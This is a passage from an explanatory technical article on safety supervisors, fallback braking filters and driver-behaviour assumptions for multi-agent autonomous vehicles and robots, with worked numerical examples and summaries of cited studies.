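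NVIDIA's Safety Force Field is a supervisor of this kind. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a similar supervisor for human drivers, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and compares it with ordinary emergency braking, which relies on the time until contact at the current closing speed. If a car drives 3 cm behind another at 36 km/h and closes the gap at 1 cm per second, contact is three seconds away, so the emergency braking system classes the situation as safe. With the limits used earlier for two cars at 20 m/s, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require a gap of about 23 m at 36 km/h.

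In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error to earn rewards. Engineers add shields to these policies, which block unsafe actions, or safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with a similar safe one. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent its own shield. In its tests, agents using some combinations of policy and shield had no collisions and still reached a high share of their targets.

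A supervisor that considers its neighbours one at a time can fail when there are several. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as a "leaky corner", a state from which an agent could avoid any one neighbour but not all of them at once. Choi and colleagues train the policy to stay out of crowded encounters, and their filter deals with the most urgent neighbour first. The method led to far fewer conflicts in tests with small Crazyflie drones and simulated air taxis, but it doesn't rule them out. A fallback trajectory does rule them out, because the supervisor checks one braking manoeuvre against all the neighbours together.

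*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control networks, discusses the same architecture for agents without bodies. It warns that supervising several independent controllers is much harder than supervising one, because the supervisors must also account for how the controllers interact.

### Unsafe learned drivers with a safety filter

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, put a filter based on fallbacks around policies that drive badly. For each action a policy proposes, the filter predicts what would happen if the vehicle took it and every vehicle then braked as hard as possible along its route. It calculates the smallest clearance that would remain between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and the edge of its lane, until everyone had stopped. If B is this clearance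 after subtracting a small safety margin, the filter requires

B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now),

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If B starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The filter chooses the acceptable action closest to the one the policy proposed, and full braking along the route is always acceptable.

Two vehicles that move at the same time share the slack between their fallback trajectories, and the one approaching the other gets more of it. Xu and colleagues show that their condition reduces to Schildbach's dividing planes when the vehicles are identical discs, the shares are equal and λ = 1. Their condition also covers rectangular vehicles that turn.

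They tested the filter with ten policies that drove fast and often collided. The simulations used maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection in Aachen, with 16 and 12 vehicles. Each policy drove both on the map it had trained on and on the other one. With each filter, they made 60 runs of one minute:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which some vehicles could no longer all brake safely | Switches to emergency braking per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles reaching their goals per second |
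|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Best of the filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Brakes fully whenever an action fails the check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Filters that look only one step ahead fail because they trigger braking too late. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stopped car and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 8.3 m to stop. If the filter lets the gap shrink by up to a fifth every 0.1 seconds, the car may keep its speed until the gap is 5 m, which is too short to stop in.

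Xu and colleagues then replaced the human drivers of 1,264 cars and vans recorded on the roundabout with filtered policies. No vehicles collided over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. They left out recordings with pedestrians or cyclists.

The filter guarantees that vehicles in this model don't collide "regardless of the policy", but only if every vehicle has the filter and broadcasts its state and route without delay. Each vehicle broadcasts its route because its fallback follows that route, and this reveals part of its goal. A fallback that others can work out from position and speed, such as stopping inside a disc, keeps the goal private but takes up more space.

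### What happens when the filter is removed

A supervised agent's safety record is weak evidence that its policy is safe on its own. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), a policy trained with a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes when run without the filter.

The filter had hidden the effects of the policy's mistakes. Suppose a robot proposes to drive into a wall at full speed, and the filter makes it turn along the wall instead. The robot earns the same reward as if it had proposed the turn, so it may never learn the difference. The filter also keeps the robot away from near-collisions, so the robot gets no practice escaping them.

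Gadipudi and colleagues reduce the problem by training the policy to copy the filter's corrections, including in made-up situations where robots are about to collide. Without a filter, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three agents, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 600 episodes. A policy trained with three agents could control teams of up to 20, but it avoided all collisions only in teams of up to eight.

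Xu and colleagues continued training their policies with the filter switched on and penalised them whenever it intervened. When they removed the filter, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per km, which is still about one collision per vehicle every 25 km.

A robot that meets a supervised neighbour relies on the neighbour's supervisor, not on the good record of the neighbour's policy. Without messages, the robot usually can't detect whether that supervisor is switched on. A supervisor in one car can also enforce constraints only on that car.

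### Assumptions about human drivers

Most road users have no supervisor, so self-driving cars have to assume limits on how others will behave. The IEEE 2846-2022 standard lists the assumptions that a safety model must at least consider in certain traffic situations.

The limits should cover behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road, where the question is whether a human driver would expect them to jump out at any moment. The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, states that the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion document from 2024 gives advice on choosing and checking values for the limits.

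*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes such values from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen. The recordings contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each situation, the limit is the highest value recorded. Among 2,832 cases of vehicles driving alongside each other, the highest sideways acceleration was 1.18 m/s².

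The highest value in a recording is a weak limit. If traffic stays the same, about one of the next 2,832 cases should exceed it. If a car on this campus relied on that limit, the first violation should come after about three more hours of similar recordings.

The limit is already too cautious for ordinary driving. In the earlier example of a car drifting towards another, the safe sideways distance was about 1.1 m with an acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s². With a limit of 1.18 m/s², it would be 4.4 m, which is more than the width of a motorway lane. The formula assumes that both cars keep up this acceleration for a full second, which the drivers in the recordings may not have done.

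Assumptions about braking involve the same trade-off. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that drivers assume the car in front won't brake as hard as a racing car can, because otherwise they would have to keep extremely long gaps.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead starts from how often a car is allowed to encounter behaviour outside the limits it assumes. Suppose other cars cut in ten times per hour, and the car is allowed to meet an unexpectedly sharp cut-in only once in 10,000 hours. The limits must then cover all but one in 100,000 cut-ins. Checking this directly would take far more than three hours of recordings.

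### How often drivers keep their distance

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) used 14.3 million data points from Waymo's traffic data to score, from 0 to 1, how well drivers keep a safe distance. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. Scores below 0.4 were rare, and some of the lowest came from errors in which the detected vehicles overlapped.

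Nearly half of the drivers therefore broke the rule at least slightly. The proof allows no violations, however slight, so these drivers cannot count as compliant agents. But following distance is only an indirect sign of whether a driver will keep the two promises, because it doesn't show whether the driver is alert enough to brake in time or is looking at a phone.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) monitors simulated drives using the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. At each moment, it records whether the situation is dangerous, judged by distance, and how the self-driving car responds. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) also uses the model's safe distances to classify situations as safe or dangerous.

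On the road, such a monitor would usually detect a violation too late. Suppose robots A and B approach head-on at 3 m/s each and can brake at 3 m/s². The separation rule requires nothing of B until the gap between their bodies is 3 m, so until then B's motion doesn't show whether it will brake. A would need a gap of 6 m to escape on its own if B kept coming. If A brakes at 3 m and B doesn't, they collide 0.6 seconds later, with A still moving at 1.2 m/s.

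### Why past behaviour cannot prove future compliance

Only encounters in which the rule required B to brake provide direct evidence that B complies with it. If B braked in all of 1,000 such encounters, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Even this estimate assumes that B's policy stays the same and that future encounters resemble past ones. A software update could change the policy, and B might meet a new situation, such as two neighbours braking at once.

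An agent's hidden goals matter even though they don't appear in the proof, because the agent may keep the rule only because breaking it has never helped it reach its goal. For example, a courier may drive carefully for years and then run a red light on the day of an urgent delivery. Someone might have predicted this from the courier's goals, but not from the driving record. A supervisor that cannot be overridden would prevent the violation whatever the agent's goal.

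In *AVOCADO* (2024), a robot uses each neighbour's past behaviour to estimate how cooperative that neighbour is, on a scale from 0 (ignores the robot) to 1 (does all it can to avoid a collision). The robot then adapts its own velocity to the estimate. This is useful with a distracted pedestrian, but the method assumes that nobody tries to force a collision. A hostile agent could cooperate until the robot came close and then steer into it.

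### Keeping more distance from unknown agents

An agent that relies on neither a supervisor nor a driving record can use passive safety instead. In the head-on example, this increases the required gap from 3 m to 4.5 m. Phan-Minh and colleagues call it "ill-posed" to guarantee anything for one agent without assumptions about the others. Even passive safety requires assuming a limit on how fast the others can move.

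An agent can apply different safety rules to different agents. A warehouse robot, for example, could apply the separation rule to other supervised robots and passive safety to people and visiting vehicles. It could use the same braking manoeuvre as its fallback for both groups, as long as the manoeuvre passes both checks.

The robot would need a way to recognise the supervised robots, such as a painted marking. In a closed warehouse, the operator can make sure every marked robot has a working supervisor. On a public road, anyone could copy the marking or switch off a marked robot's supervisor.

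### One violator among compliant agents

If one agent breaks the rule, the others still have some protection from each other. Suppose 50 vehicles share an intersection and one of them, V, starts ignoring the rest. The other 49 had each already found a fallback that passed its check, so their stopping regions do not overlap. If all 49 now carry out their fallbacks, each stays inside its own region and no two of them can touch, so any first collision must involve V. Of the 1,225 pairs, 49 include V, and the other 1,176 remain protected.

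The argument covers only the first collision, because V may push the vehicle it hits into a neighbour's region. Compliant vehicles far from V can keep driving as long as they follow the rule, because the proof treats each pair of vehicles separately. If V leaves a compliant vehicle with no acceptable new plan, that vehicle can still use its stored fallback, which keeps it clear of the other compliant vehicles but not necessarily of V.

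An improvised swerve can remove this protection. Suppose robots A and B, each with a radius of 1 m, drive side by side at 3 m/s with a 40 cm gap between them. A cart cuts in front of A from the side away from B. If A brakes in a straight line, the cart may hit it, but A won't hit B. If A instead swerves towards B at 3 m/s² and B drives straight on, A hits B about half a second later at a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s, even though both robots had followed the rule until the cart appeared.

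The swerve might still do less harm if the cart is heavy and fast, because a collision with it could be much worse than bumping into B. The one-violator argument concerns who can be involved in the first collision, not how bad it is. But if A is allowed to swerve whenever that seems better, B can no longer rely on A's fallback and must always keep more distance.

A can keep the protection and still swerve if it first checks that the whole manoeuvre stays clear of B's stopping region. In the example, A could use half of the 40 cm between the robots, which would rarely be enough to avoid a cart.

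The compliant agents must also keep meeting their obligations to each other after V has broken the rule. In the agreements that Phan-Minh and colleagues propose, an agent has obligations only as long as its surroundings behave as it assumes. If A treated V's violation as ending all of A's obligations, B would lose its protection from A just when B needed it. The agreement should therefore specify A's obligations to each neighbour separately.

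### An agent with weak brakes

An agent can break the rule by accident. Suppose every agent expects B to brake at 3 m/s², but B's worn brakes allow only 2 m/s². From 3 m/s, B needs 2.25 m to stop instead of 1.5 m, so it overshoots its stopping region by 0.75 m.

Nobody can detect this while B cruises, because its position and speed look normal. Once B has braked for 0.2 seconds, it is moving at 2.6 m/s instead of 2.4 m/s, a difference a good sensor can measure. But the other agents can respond only within the room they have left. B counts as the violator in the one-violator argument, even though it runs the correct program and brakes as hard as it can.

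The vehicles in the study by Xu and colleagues broadcast their individual limits, whereas Schildbach's robots are all identical. In the simulations with recorded traffic, cars could brake at 6 m/s² and vans at 5 m/s². If a van broadcast a car's braking limit, it would need 3.2 m more to stop from 50 km/h than that limit implies.

If every agent assumed the weakest braking it might meet, weak brakes would be safe. In the head-on example, assuming 2 m/s² for both robots instead of 3 m/s² raises the required gap from 3 m to 4.5 m, the same gap that passive safety requires with good brakes. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims for a deterministic guarantee. But the guarantee can hold only for vehicles that meet the assumed limits, and brakes vary with wear, load and road conditions.

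### Taking advantage of cautious agents

Other agents have an incentive to take advantage of an agent that is certain to brake. For example, a pedestrian who knows that an approaching car will stop can save time by stepping out, at almost no risk.

The learned policies in the study by Xu and colleagues behaved similarly at the roundabout. Human drivers were more likely than not to enter ahead of a car already on the roundabout once that car was at least 3.89 seconds away. For the filtered policies, the threshold was 1.39 seconds. The filter contains no right-of-way rules, so it allows any entry it can certify as safe, even if another car has to brake.

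In one case, a car on the roundabout had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. It loses about one second if it brakes and accelerates again as hard as the simulation allows. The human driver in the same situation waited 5.4 seconds for that car and two others. Overall, this behaviour saved time because every vehicle could push in as well as give way. In mixed traffic, vehicles that pushed in would save time, while those that always braked would lose it.

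The vehicles that pushed in followed the separation rule, so a monitor for that rule would not have reported them. Nistér and colleagues define yielding more strictly, as leaving enough margin that the other driver never has to brake or steer away. A monitor could use this definition to count how often an agent makes others brake when it should have given way, but it would need data on who had priority.

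The habit becomes dangerous if people rely on the best braking they have seen. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 m in front of a car that is travelling at 10 m/s and starts braking after 0.2 seconds. On a dry road, the car brakes at 7 m/s² and stops after 9.1 m. On a wet road, it can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 14.5 m and hits the pedestrian, who could not have learned this from a hundred successful crossings on dry days.

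### Several agents acting together

When several vehicles break the rule, any first collision still involves at least one of them, but fewer pairs remain protected. Slightly more than a fifth of the drivers in the Waymo data scored below 0.75 for keeping their distance. If ten of 50 vehicles broke the rule, 780 of the 1,225 pairs (64%) would remain protected. Violators could also work together to trap a compliant vehicle; the two carts in the corridor trapped one without any plan.

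Agents can trap a robot without breaking the separation rule. Suppose all robots have a radius of 1 m. If three of them slowly approach a waiting robot and stop evenly spaced around it, with their centres 2.3 m from its centre, the gaps between them are slightly narrower than the robot, so it cannot leave until one of them moves. No robot has touched it and every stopping region is clear, so the safety guarantee still holds, but the robot makes no progress.

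Vehicles can also fail together because they run the same software. Suppose each of 50 vehicles has a 1% chance of breaking the rule on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 fail on the same day is negligible. If the failures come from a shared software update, that chance may be 1%, even though each vehicle's failure rate is the same, and no protected pairs would be left when it happened.
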